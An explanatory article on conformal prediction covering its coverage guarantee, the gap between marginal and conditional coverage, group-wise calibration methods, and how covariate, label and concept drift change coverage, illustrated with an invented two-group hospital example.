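# Why prediction sets lose conditional coverage under distribution drift, and how to tell drift from noise

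## How a prediction set gets its coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach an error guarantee to a model's predictions. An ordinary classifier returns one answer for each input, such as a patient's diagnosis. A conformal predictor returns a prediction set, which is a list of labels or, when the model predicts a number, usually an interval. The set contains the true label with a probability the user picks in advance, often 90%. Statisticians call this probability the coverage of the set, and the remaining 10% the miscoverage.

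*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), traces conformal prediction to work that Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published in 1998. The coverage guarantee holds for any model, data distribution and sample size, but it needs one assumption, roughly that the data arriving after deployment resemble the data used to set up the predictor. That is a lot to assume in medicine, where patients, diseases and clinical practice all change and developers often have no plan for detecting the changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for post-deployment surveillance.

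### Split conformal prediction

The version in widest use is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. It keeps two sets of labelled examples apart. The training set serves to fit the model, and the calibration set serves to measure how wrong the fitted model tends to be. (Full conformal prediction, the more general method, uses all the data for both jobs, but the user must then refit the model for every candidate label.) The procedure has five steps:

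1. Train a model on the training set, by any method.
2. Choose a score (in full, a nonconformity score): a function s(x, y) that is large when label y fits input x badly according to the model.
3. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples, using its true label.
4. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold q. Here α is the miscoverage that the user will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
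5. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and return all the labels whose score is at most q.

For a classifier, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses one minus the probability that the model assigns to the label as the score. For a numerical outcome, a common score is the absolute difference between the outcome and the model's prediction. The prediction set is then the prediction plus or minus q, which is equally wide for every case. Dividing the difference by an estimate of the local noise gives wider intervals where outcomes vary more.

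A small case shows the mechanics. Suppose a hospital has a model that sorts patients with breathing trouble into four diagnoses, and nine calibration patients whose diagnosis the doctors have confirmed. One minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis yields nine scores, here already sorted:

0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.16, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.58, 0.74

For 90% coverage, α is 0.1 and the rank is ⌈0.9 × 10⌉ = 9, so the threshold is the largest score, 0.74. For a tenth patient, the model gives probability 0.55 to pneumonia, 0.30 to bronchitis, 0.10 to heart failure and 0.05 to asthma, so the scores are 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95. Only the scores for pneumonia and bronchitis are below the threshold, so these two diagnoses form the prediction set.

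With an 80% target, the rank would be 8, the threshold would be 0.58, and the set would contain only pneumonia. With a 95% target, the rank would be ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, but there are only nine calibration scores. By convention, the threshold is then infinite and the set contains all four diagnoses, so it always includes the correct one but rules nothing out. A finite threshold requires at least nine calibration scores for a 90% target and nineteen for a 95% target.

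The "+ 1" in the rank matters in small samples. If the threshold is the ninth smallest of ten calibration scores, 90% of the calibration patients lie at or below it, but the coverage for a new patient is only 9/11, or about 82%, because the new patient's score belongs in the ranking too, as the proof below shows.

### Exchangeability

The guarantee assumes that the examples are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution is the same in every order. Formally, let the random variables Z₁, …, Zₘ be the examples, each an input together with its label. They are exchangeable if, for any permutation σ, the sequence Z₁, …, Zₘ has the same distribution as Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(m). For example, if a stack of patient records is exchangeable and someone removes the dates, every ordering of the stack is equally likely to be the true one, and nothing in the records shows which patient came last.

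Much of statistics starts from a stronger assumption, that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that every example comes from the same distribution and knowing some examples gives no information about the others. Any i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but an exchangeable sequence need not be i.i.d. If a clerk pulls files at random from a cabinet without putting them back, each draw changes what is left, so the draws are dependent, but every order of the same files is equally likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues give another example, with two variables that take the values 0 and 1. The outcomes (0, 1) and (1, 0) each have probability 3/8, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/8. After a 0, a 1 is three times as likely as another 0, so the variables are dependent, but they are exchangeable because swapping them doesn't change any of the probabilities.

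Exchangeable variables can depend on each other, provided that the dependence is symmetric, but their order in time cannot matter. Each variable must have the same distribution, which rules out trends and sudden breaks. But one patient's daily blood pressure readings may all have the same distribution and still not be exchangeable, because each reading resembles the previous day's reading more than it resembles one from last month.

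### The proof

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new patient's true label, which nobody knows yet. Assume for now that no two scores are equal.

The prediction set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at most q, the k-th smallest calibration score. For any list of distinct scores, this is equivalent to Sₙ₊₁ having rank at most k among all n + 1 scores. If Sₙ₊₁ is below q, at most k − 1 calibration scores are below it, so its rank is at most k. If it is above q, at least k calibration scores are below it, so its rank is at least k + 1.

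Probability comes in next. The same fixed function turns every example into its score, so if the n + 1 examples are exchangeable, the n + 1 scores are exchangeable as well. All (n + 1)! orderings of the scores are then equally likely. The new score holds any given rank in n! of those orderings, which gives each rank from 1 to n + 1 the probability n!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1). Hence

P(the set contains the true label) = P(rank of Sₙ₊₁ ≤ k) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

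Exchangeability is needed only to show that the new score's rank is uniform. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) describes the test point as having "no special status" amongst the calibration data. In the hospital case, the tenth patient's score is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks. The set misses the true diagnosis only when that score is the highest, which happens one time in ten.

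Without ties between scores, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples. Ties can only raise coverage. With 500 calibration examples, which Angelopoulos and Bates describe as a moderate number, the excess without ties is at most 0.2 percentage points. Actual coverage for a 90% target is therefore very close to 90%, which leaves almost no margin to absorb a change in the data.

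The probability in the proof is an average over the draws of both the calibration set and the new patient. This average is called marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a doctor whose forecasts are right at the stated rate across all the patients who might arrive at the clinic. The proof does not guarantee conditional coverage, which is the rate for a given patient, group or diagnosis.

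### What the model has to do with it

The proof does not assume that the model is accurate. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that coverage holds even if the model "is an extremely poor fit to the data". A poor model makes the sets larger, so valid coverage alone is weak evidence that a predictor is useful. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The prediction set is then a random selection of labels, just large enough to include the true label at the promised rate. In the hospital case, each diagnosis would have a 90% chance of inclusion whatever the patient's symptoms, so the average set would hold 3.6 of the four diagnoses.

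The proof requires the score function to be fixed before calibration begins. If the hospital calibrates on the patients it used for training, the model has already fitted those patients, so their scores will tend to be too low, and so will the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a subtler version of this mistake as an exercise, in which an analyst calibrates two models, compares their errors on the calibration set and keeps the better one. The guarantee no longer holds, because the calibration patients influenced the choice of score and the new patient did not.

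The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable given the training data. The training data can be old or come from another country. A mismatch between the training and calibration data makes the sets larger but leaves marginal coverage intact. Coverage is at risk only when the calibration data differ from the data seen in deployment.

### Three kinds of shift

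Drift is any change after deployment in the distribution that generates inputs and labels. Write P for that distribution at calibration and Q for the distribution later on. Either one factors in two ways, as the distribution of inputs times that of labels given inputs, or as the distribution of labels times that of inputs given labels:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y).

The usual names for kinds of drift depend on which of these factors changes.

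Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so Q(x) ≠ P(x), but Q(y | x) = P(y | x) still holds. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from health records. If the tool is used on patients much older than those in its data, the distribution of inputs changes, but a patient of a given age with given vital signs has the same risk as before.

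Label shift changes how common the classes are but not how the features are distributed within each class: Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(x | y) = P(x | y). *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2020) uses the example of an outbreak of dengue, a mosquito-borne viral infection. A classifier diagnoses dengue from measurements such as temperature, vomiting and white blood cell count. In an outbreak, the share of patients with dengue rises, but the distribution of these measurements stays the same among patients with dengue and among patients without it.

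Under concept shift, Q(y | x) no longer equals P(y | x). For the sepsis tool, Prinster and colleagues imagine a new microbial strain that is especially severe in children. A child would then have a different risk from a child with an identical record seen last year, and inspecting the inputs alone would not reveal the change.

Dolin and colleagues use "concept drift" only when the distribution of inputs stays the same, but the broader definition covers any change in the distribution of labels given the inputs, P(y | x). Under the broader definition, concept drift overlaps with label shift, which normally changes P(y | x) too. In an example from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), an epidemic may substantially raise the probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia, even though pneumonia still causes the same cough.

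All three break the proof in the same way. The calibration examples come from P and the new example comes from Q, so swapping the new example with an old one changes the joint distribution. Exchangeability fails, and the rank of the new score need no longer be uniform. The counting argument still holds, but k/(n + 1) need no longer be the probability of coverage. Coverage can still hold without the guarantee. Prinster and colleagues, for example, class as benign a mild shift towards young adults, whom the training data represent well and whose sepsis risk is lower and easier to predict.

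### A hospital with two groups of patients

An invented example will be useful for following what drift does to coverage. A hospital runs a predictor with a target of 90%. Its patients fall into two groups. Group A makes up 90% of them, and for these patients the prediction set contains the true diagnosis 93% of the time. Group B makes up the other 10%, and for them the figure is 63%. Across the whole hospital, coverage is

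0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.63 = 0.837 + 0.063 = 0.90.

The predictor exactly meets its marginal coverage target as long as the two groups' shares and the coverage within each group do not change.

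## Marginal coverage and conditional coverage

In the two-group hospital, the overall coverage of 90% and group B's 63% are both correct, because they are averages over different patients. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) describes a similar case, where a predictor errs for 10% of men and for no women. With equal numbers of men and women, its overall error rate is 5%, but Vovk remarks that both groups could be unhappy with that description.

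### Kinds of conditional coverage

Write C(X) for the prediction set at input X, and Y for the true label. Marginal coverage is P(Y ∈ C(X)). Conditional coverage is the same probability restricted to some of the cases, and there are several ways to restrict it:

- Coverage given the input, P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x), is the rate among patients with exactly the record x.
- Coverage given a group, P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G), is the rate among patients whose records fall in G, such as everyone over 80.
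- Coverage given the class, P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y), is the rate among patients who actually have diagnosis y.
- Coverage given the past is the rate for the next case, given everything observed before it.

(Vovk also conditions on the calibration set, which separates the luck of that one draw from the rest.)

If coverage is at least 90% given every input, it is also at least 90% in every group of inputs and marginally, because both are averages of numbers that are at least 90%. Marginal coverage of 90% doesn't guarantee 90% coverage in every group, as group B shows. Coverage given the class neither implies coverage given the input nor follows from it. Suppose the two groups in the hospital have the same mix of diagnoses, and coverage within each group is the same for every diagnosis. Then every diagnosis has the same 90% coverage as the hospital as a whole, so the predictor meets its target for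 each class but misses it in group B. Conversely, if 95% of the patients with a certain record have pneumonia and 5% have asthma, the set {pneumonia} has 95% coverage given that record but never covers the asthma patients who have it.

The idea of coverage given the past comes from econometrics, where forecasters issue an interval for tomorrow's exchange rate or portfolio return. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most of the literature tested only whether intervals had the right coverage overall, even where the size of the errors clearly changed over time. When markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods, an interval of constant width can contain the outcome on 90% of days over a decade and still be too wide in every calm period and too narrow in every turbulent one.

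The tests use a series of indicators, where I_t is 1 if the outcome at time t fell inside the interval computed the day before, and 0 otherwise. Correct coverage given the past of this series means that P(I_t = 1 | I_1, …, I_{t−1}) = 1 − α at every t. The indicators are then independent, and each equals 1 with probability 1 − α. Weron's *CHRISTOF*, a program that runs Christoffersen's tests, therefore reports one result for the overall rate, one for independence and one for the two together.

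In the hospital, this kind of coverage depends on the order in which patients arrive. If patients from both groups arrive at random, earlier hits and misses don't help predict the next one, and coverage given the past indicators is 90%. If all the group B patients come on one day in ten, the long-run rate is still 90%, but anyone who knows which days those are should expect 63% coverage on them and 93% on the others.

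### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

A patient would most like to have coverage given the input, but Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee it for all distributions when the input is not an atom. An atom is an input whose exact value has positive probability, such as a record of three yes-or-no answers. A record that includes a continuous measurement is normally not an atom, because no two patients will share it exactly.

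Suppose a method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α given the input, for every distribution and almost every input. Vovk shows that, for a numerical outcome, the prediction set at almost every non-atom then has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. For a classifier, each label is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, however implausible it is, so the sets are on average at least as large as those that random scores would give. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proves a closely related lemma for numerical outcomes. Barber and colleagues restate the two results together as a single result, that the set has infinite expected length at almost every non-atom.

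The proof compares two scenarios that we can't distinguish using the data. Suppose a method with a 90% coverage guarantee leaves asthma out of the prediction set 11% of the time for patients in some region E of the input space.

1. Shrink E until the method's data almost never include a patient from it. This is possible because E contains no atoms, so it has parts of arbitrarily small positive probability. If E has probability one in a million and the method uses 1,000 labelled examples, the chance that any of them falls in E is about 0.1%.
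2. Imagine a second world that is identical outside E, but in which every patient in E has asthma.
3. The data from the two worlds differ only if an example falls in E. In the second world, therefore, the method still leaves asthma out for patients in E at least 10.9% of the time.
4. In that world asthma is the correct diagnosis for all of them, so coverage in E is at most 89.1%. This contradicts the guarantee, which was supposed to hold in every world.

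For numerical outcomes, the labels in E in the second world are spread evenly over a range so wide that any prediction set of limited length misses nearly all of them.

The theorem restricts what a method can guarantee without assumptions. It doesn't imply that coverage given the input is poor for any particular predictor on any particular population. It also doesn't apply to atoms, which are single input values with positive probability. If many patients share exactly the same record, a method can calibrate using only those patients.

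### What smoothness assumptions buy

The second world in the proof is strange because patients just inside E have nothing in common with patients just outside it. If we assume that such jumps do not occur, we can learn about a patient from others with similar inputs. Lei and Wasserman assume, among other things, that the density of inputs is bounded above and away from zero, and that the density of the label changes gradually with the input: |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for some constant L.

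Their method divides the input space into small cubes and calibrates separately in each. Coverage within each cube is at least 1 − α for any distribution. If the smoothness assumptions also hold, then as the sample grows and the cubes shrink, the worst shortfall in coverage over all inputs tends to zero, and the sets approach the smallest ones that someone who knew the distribution could build.

The approach converges slowly when there are many inputs. The error shrinks at the rate (log n / n)^(β/(β(d+2)+1)), where n is the sample size, d is the number of input variables and β measures how smooth the density of the label is. Lei and Wasserman also prove that, in the most common case, no method can achieve a faster rate under the same assumptions. With β = 1 the exponent is 1/(d + 3), so, ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 16 times as much data with one input variable and about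 8,000 times as much with ten. A hospital record has far more than ten variables, and Lei and Wasserman call their bands unsuitable for high-dimensional problems.

Later methods try to improve conditional coverage by estimating how uncertain the label is at each input. *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) sorts them into two families. Some change the score, for instance by dividing each error by an estimate of the local noise, and keep a single threshold. Others keep the score and vary the threshold by giving more weight to calibration examples near the new input. For both families, the paper bounds the error in conditional coverage by three terms: the error in estimating the score, the sampling error of calibration, and the mismatch between the scores used for calibration and the scores at the new input. More data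 reduces the first two. The mismatch disappears only if the score or the weights are well chosen, so a larger calibration set won't remove it when a poor score is used with a single threshold.

### Guarantees for every group above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues looked for a guarantee between marginal coverage and the impossible guarantee of full conditional coverage. They ask for coverage of at least 1 − α in every group G that makes up at least a share δ of the population. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population would have at least 95% coverage, and only smaller groups could have lower coverage.

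One way to get this is to run an ordinary conformal predictor with marginal miscoverage αδ in place of α. The proof takes one line. Call it a miss when the set does not contain the true label. For any group G with P(X ∈ G) ≥ δ,

αδ ≥ P(miss) ≥ P(miss and X ∈ G) = P(X ∈ G) × P(miss | X ∈ G) ≥ δ × P(miss | X ∈ G).

Dividing by δ gives P(miss | X ∈ G) ≤ α. Covering 99.5% of the whole population is therefore enough to cover at least 95% of every group that makes up a tenth of it. However, a finite threshold then requires at least 199 calibration scores instead of 19, and the prediction sets grow for everyone. If the errors are normally distributed, the intervals become 43% wider, and the increase is larger with heavier tails.

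No method does much better. Suppose a method misses 5% of all cases. Those cases and an equal number of others form a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and the method misses half of that group. To keep the miss rate at or below 5% in every group of this size, the method can miss at most 0.5% of all cases (5% of a tenth).

This argument has a gap, because a group has to be defined by inputs alone and a miss also depends on the label. Barber and colleagues close it for the case where no single input has positive probability. They replace the population with a very long list of cases drawn from it. No two cases on the list share an input, so any collection of them can be defined by its inputs alone. A method with a much smaller sample cannot distinguish the list from the original population, so its guarantee has to hold on both.

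Let L be the average length of the shortest sets that reach marginal coverage 1 − αδ, built with full knowledge of the distribution. Their theorem implies that any method with the group guarantee has an average length of at least (1 − α)L. In the example, that is 95% of the average length of the shortest sets with 99.5% marginal coverage. The bound is slightly below L because a method may return an empty set for a few cases chosen at random.

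The same inequality also bounds a group's miscoverage under an ordinary marginal guarantee. If marginal miscoverage is α, then miscoverage in a group with share δ is at most α/δ. For a 90% target, this bound is 0.1/δ.

| Group's share of the population | Lowest coverage in the group if marginal coverage is 90% | Marginal coverage that ensures 90% in every such group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 95% |
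| 25% | 60% | 97.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 0% | 99% |
| 5% | 0% | 99.5% |

Coverage in group A, which has 90% of the hospital's patients, can't fall below 88.9%. Coverage in group B can fall to zero, because marginal coverage would still be 90% if the predictor always covered group A and never covered group B. In general, the marginal guarantee can hold even if the predictor never covers a group whose share of the population is at most α.

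### Separate calibration for chosen groups

The proof of the lower bound uses groups that nobody would name, such as the set of all misses. The problem becomes much easier if the user lists the groups that matter beforehand. Mondrian conformal prediction splits the cases into categories that do not overlap and computes a separate threshold for each, applying the usual rank rule to only the calibration examples in that category. The proof for marginal coverage then holds within each category, so coverage there is at least 1 − α.

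The categories can also be the classes. A new patient's true class is unknown, but the predictor doesn't need it, because it compares each candidate label's score with the threshold for that label and keeps the label if the score is low enough.

Vovk tried this on Spambase, a standard collection of 4,601 emails labelled as spam or genuine, using 999 for calibration and a target miscoverage of 5%. The table gives averages over eight random splits.

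| | One threshold | One threshold per class |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoverage overall | 5.75% | 5.11% |
| Miscoverage for genuine email | 3.64% | 5.10% |
| Miscoverage for spam | 9.06% | 5.15% |
| Sets with both labels | 0.41% | 1.15% |

Calibrating each class separately removed the difference between the classes but produced somewhat more sets that contain more than one class. With a single threshold, miscoverage also differed between groups of inputs, at 6.70% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% for messages with many.

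The main drawback is that each category needs enough calibration data of its own. Of the 500 calibration patients, about 50 belong to group B. That is enough for a 90% threshold, although a threshold based on 50 scores varies a good deal from one calibration set to the next. A group with a 1% share would contribute about five patients, fewer than the nine needed for a finite threshold. Vovk advises against letting a typical category fall much below 100 examples. The number of categories also grows quickly when attributes are combined, since five age bands, two sexes and four hospital sites make 40. The guarantee within each category is still only an average, so group B could contain a smaller group with much lower coverage.

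Real groups often overlap, as when a patient is both over 80 and diabetic. Barber and colleagues handle this by computing a threshold for every sufficiently large group that contains the patient and using the largest. Whether the resulting sets are useful depends on how rich the family of groups is. The measure they use is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the family can divide in every possible way. For balls in a space with d input variables it is d + 1. If the dimension is far below δn/log²n, where n is the number of calibration examples, the sets come close to the best that this approach allows. If almost every collection of 2n + 2 points can be divided in every possible way, with n now the size of the whole sample, the guarantee costs as much as one for all groups. (This second result assumes that the guarantee holds for all exchangeable data,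 not just for independent draws.)

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) allows groups that overlap, depend on both input and label, and include a patient with some probability. The method fits one threshold function to all the calibration scores by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile as a function of group membership. The error in group coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the average number of examples per group, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. This rate is the best possible for groups defined by inputs.

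Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, point out that most of these guarantees have one form. Treat miscoverage as a function α(x) of the input. Each guarantee requires a weighted average of α(x) to stay at or below α, for every weighting in some family. A single constant weighting gives marginal coverage, weights of 1 inside a group and 0 outside it give group coverage, and weights concentrated on one point give coverage at that input. The choice of family therefore settles both what the user can promise and how much data the promise takes. (Some of these families also give guarantees under covariate shift, because such a shift amounts to a reweighting of the inputs.)

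### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

Coverage gaps between groups occur in practice even without drift. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two models to forecast Alzheimer's disease markers, such as brain-scan measurements and cognitive scores, one to four years after a first visit. Their data came from two research cohorts, of 400 and 658 people. They divided the people in each cohort into calibration and test sets, so the two sets came from the same source. For nearly every attribute, they chose the highest-risk subgroup before looking at coverage.

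With a single threshold and a 90% target, one of the models covered 90.6% of test visits by men in the smaller cohort, but 85.4% of visits by people aged 80 or over and 82.5% of visits by people with a high score on a dementia severity scale. The last figure is weak evidence by itself because it comes from only 40 visits, which gives a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. The average over subgroups defined by genetic risk or disease severity is more convincing. It fell short of the target by 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 8.9. The average shortfall for demographic subgroups was zero because shortfalls in some, such as the oldest patients, offset surpluses in others.

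The abstract reports that "population-level bands" under-cover high-risk subgroups in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target. The body of the paper attributes the 57 to "a standard recipe", and its breakdown doesn't support the abstract's stronger wording. A single threshold under-covered 44% of the high-risk subgroups, and Mondrian calibration under-covered 71%.

Mondrian calibration did worse, despite its guarantee for each group, because Zhong and colleagues did not allow infinite intervals. When a subgroup had too few calibration scores, they used the largest one as the threshold. With n scores, coverage is then n/(n + 1), which is 67% for two scores and 80% for four. At a 95% target, Mondrian calibration covered only 58% of visits by people with two copies of the main risk gene.

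The audit therefore separates two causes of low coverage. Coverage falls short in rare subgroups when they have their own threshold, and more data corrects this. It also falls short when subgroups with unusually large forecast errors share a threshold with everyone else, a problem that more data from the same population does not fix. Zhong and colleagues combined separate thresholds with calibration scores pooled across ten splits of the data, and never let a subgroup's threshold fall below the shared one. This brought 91% of the high-risk subgroups up to target. Intervals for patients with severe dementia scores were about twice as wide as the reference intervals. Coverage for patients with both a severe score and the risk gene stayed near 91%, against a target of 95%, with about 12 calibration visits for that group.

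### Estimating conditional coverage

An audit like this one finds gaps only in the groups that someone thought to check. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure conditional coverage without naming the groups first. A common measure, CovGap, clusters the test inputs automatically and averages the distance between each cluster's coverage and the target. Another, worst-slab coverage, is the lowest coverage found among many slices of the input space.

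In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) treat checking conditional coverage as a prediction problem. They mark each labelled test case as a hit (1) or a miss (0), train a classifier to predict the mark from the input, and score the classifier only on held-out cases. If coverage is 90% at every input, the input doesn't help to predict a miss, so no classifier can beat a constant forecast of 90%. If a classifier does beat that forecast, coverage is off target at some inputs. The improvement in average loss, which Braun and colleagues call the excess risk of the target coverage, measures how far off it is.

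The best possible classifier has a lower squared-error loss than a constant 90% forecast, and the difference is the average of (p(X) − 0.9)², where p(X) is coverage given the input. If coverage in the hospital depends only on the group, the best forecast is 93% for group A and 63% for group B. Its loss is 0.0819, compared with 0.0900 for the constant forecast. The difference is 0.0081, so the root-mean-square deviation from the target is 0.09, or 9 percentage points. A different loss function gives the average absolute deviation, which here is 0.90 × 3 + 0.10 × 27 = 5.4 points.

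A real classifier will be worse than the best possible one, so apart from sampling noise the estimate is too low. Braun and colleagues tested how much this matters on artificial data with eight input variables, only one of which affected the spread of the outcome. Using 1,500 test cases, they compared ordinary conformal sets with ideal sets that had exactly 90% coverage at every input.

| Measure | Ordinary sets | Ideal sets |
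|---|---|---|
| Average absolute deviation, estimated with a classifier | 0.091 (true value 0.098) | −0.005 (true value 0) |
| CovGap | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 |

CovGap barely distinguished the two cases, because the clusters were only weakly related to the one variable that mattered. Worst-slab coverage indicated a serious failure even for the ideal sets, because a search over many small slices will always find some with low coverage by chance.

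The classifier's estimate can also miss differences in coverage. A value near zero may mean that coverage is even, or that the classifier was too weak or lacked the variable that separates the groups. The estimate is also an average over patients, so small groups have little effect on it. If 1% of the hospital's patients were never covered and the rest had equal coverage, with 90% coverage overall, the average absolute deviation would be only 1.8 percentage points.

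## How drift breaks conditional coverage

Overall coverage in the two-group hospital could fall because more patients come from group B, whose coverage was always low, or because the prediction sets start to miss patients they used to cover. These problems have different remedies, and a falling average does not show which one has occurred.

### A change in the mix and a change in the rates

Hold the predictor fixed, including its threshold. Let c_P(x) be its coverage at input x at the time of calibration, and c_Q(x) its coverage at the same input after the drift. Overall coverage is the average of these rates over the inputs that arrive, so it was E_P[c_P(X)] and becomes E_Q[c_Q(X)]. Adding and subtracting E_Q[c_P(X)], the old rates averaged over the new inputs, gives

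E_Q[c_Q(X)] − E_P[c_P(X)] = (E_Q[c_P(X)] − E_P[c_P(X)]) + E_Q[c_Q(X) − c_P(X)].

The difference in round brackets is the mix term, which keeps the old rates and changes only the inputs. The rest is the rate term, which is the change in coverage at each input, averaged over the new inputs.

Covariate shift does not change P(y | x), and the predictor still returns the same set for the same input, so coverage at each input stays the same and the rate term is zero. If concept shift occurs while the input distribution stays the same, the mix term is zero instead. Concept shift does not always change coverage. If a patient's set contains both pneumonia and bronchitis, and pneumonia becomes more likely at the expense of bronchitis, the set contains the true diagnosis as often as before. Label shift usually affects both terms.

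The mix term can also be written as a covariance. Let w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) be the density ratio, the factor by which input x has become more common. Its average under P is 1, so

mix term = E_P[(w(X) − 1) c_P(X)] = Cov_P(w(X), c_P(X)).

Covariate shift lowers overall coverage only if inputs with poor coverage become more common. If coverage is the same at every input, covariate shift can't change overall coverage.

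The covariance can also be positive. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the input x lies between 0 and 1, the outcome is normal with standard deviation 1 + x, and every interval extends 2.51 to either side of zero. Coverage is then about 99% at x = 0 and 79% at x = 1. Overall coverage was 90.0% with inputs spread evenly, and rose to 94.6% when low values of x became more common. Recalibrating on the new inputs would have cut the half-width to 2.13, so the shift left the intervals wider than necessary.

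### Three drifts in the hospital

The table applies the decomposition to three changes in the hospital. The terms are in percentage points.

| | Before | B grows to half of all patients | Coverage in B falls | A improves and B worsens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group B | 10% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Coverage in A | 93% | 93% | 93% | 95% |
| Coverage in B | 63% | 63% | 33% | 45% |
| Mix term | | −12 | 0 | 0 |
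| Rate term | | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Overall coverage | 90% | 78% | 87% | 90% |
| Misses per 1,000 patients, A and B | 63 and 37 | 35 and 185 | 63 and 67 | 45 and 55 |

Suppose first that the hospital takes over a clinic whose patients mostly belong to group B. The mix term is (0.50 − 0.90) × 0.93 + (0.50 − 0.10) × 0.63 = −0.12, and overall coverage drops to 78%. This is the largest fall in the table, yet no patient's chance of a correct set has worsened. Coverage in group B was 63% from the start, but it had little effect on the average because only a tenth of patients were in that group.

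Now suppose the mix stays the same but a new strain of an infection produces unfamiliar symptoms in group B. Coverage in that group falls from 63% to 33%, and missed diagnoses there nearly double. Overall coverage falls by only 0.10 × 30 = 3 points, a quarter of the fall that the harmless-looking takeover caused.

In the last column, the rate term is 0.90 × 2 − 0.10 × 18 = 0, so overall coverage stays at 90% while group B loses 18 points. Because group A is nine times as large as group B, each point that group A gains offsets nine points lost in group B. Group A could gain up to seven points, enough to offset a fall in group B's coverage from 63% to zero.

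The two terms can also cancel each other. If group B's coverage falls to 33% and its share halves to 5%, perhaps because dissatisfied patients go elsewhere, the mix term is +1.5 points and the rate term is −1.5, so overall coverage is again 90%.

The example assumes that coverage is equal for everyone in a group, which is rarely true of real groups. If group B includes inpatients with low coverage and outpatients with higher coverage, the group's coverage falls when inpatients become more common, even if nothing changes for either kind of patient. A fall in a group's coverage therefore doesn't prove concept shift.

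### Conditional coverage as protection against covariate shift

If equal coverage at every input protects against every covariate shift, then equal coverage across a few groups should protect against some of them. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, made this exact. Coverage is 1 − α at almost every input if and only if

E[f(X) (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f,

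where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise. Now require this only for the functions in some class F. Take a non-negative f from the class and imagine a population in which each input is more or less common than before in proportion to f(x), while the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same. Dividing the equation by E[f(X)] shows that coverage in this new population is 1 − α. A conditional guarantee over the class F is therefore the same thing as a marginal guarantee under every covariate shift in F.

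Suppose F contains a function that is 1 in group A and 0 in group B, another that is the reverse, and all combinations of the two. The shifts in F then include every mix of the two groups. A predictor with 90% coverage in each group would have kept 90% when group B grew to half of the patients, but it might not have if the mix of patients within group B had changed.

Gibbs and colleagues build such a predictor by replacing the single threshold with a function g(x) from the class F. They fit g by quantile regression, which minimises a loss equal to 1 − α times the difference when a score is above g and α times the difference when it is below. If g has to be constant, the result is the usual split conformal threshold. The fit includes the new patient, using a candidate label's score in place of the unknown true score, and the prediction set includes that label if its score is at most g(x).

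The proof uses the fact that at the minimum, the derivative of the total loss is zero in the direction of every f in the class. Ignoring scores that lie exactly on the fitted function, this means

(1/(n + 1)) Σ f(Xᵢ) (1{Sᵢ ≤ g(Xᵢ)} − (1 − α)) = 0,

where the sum runs over the n calibration examples and the new one. The regression treats all n + 1 examples alike, so if they are exchangeable, every summand has the same expectation, and that expectation must be zero.

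In the full theorem, which allows for scores that fall on the fitted function, coverage in each chosen group is at least 1 − α. If the scores are continuous, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most the number of groups divided by (n + 1)P(G). With 500 calibration patients and the hospital's two groups, the excess is at most 4 percentage points in group B and 0.4 in group A.

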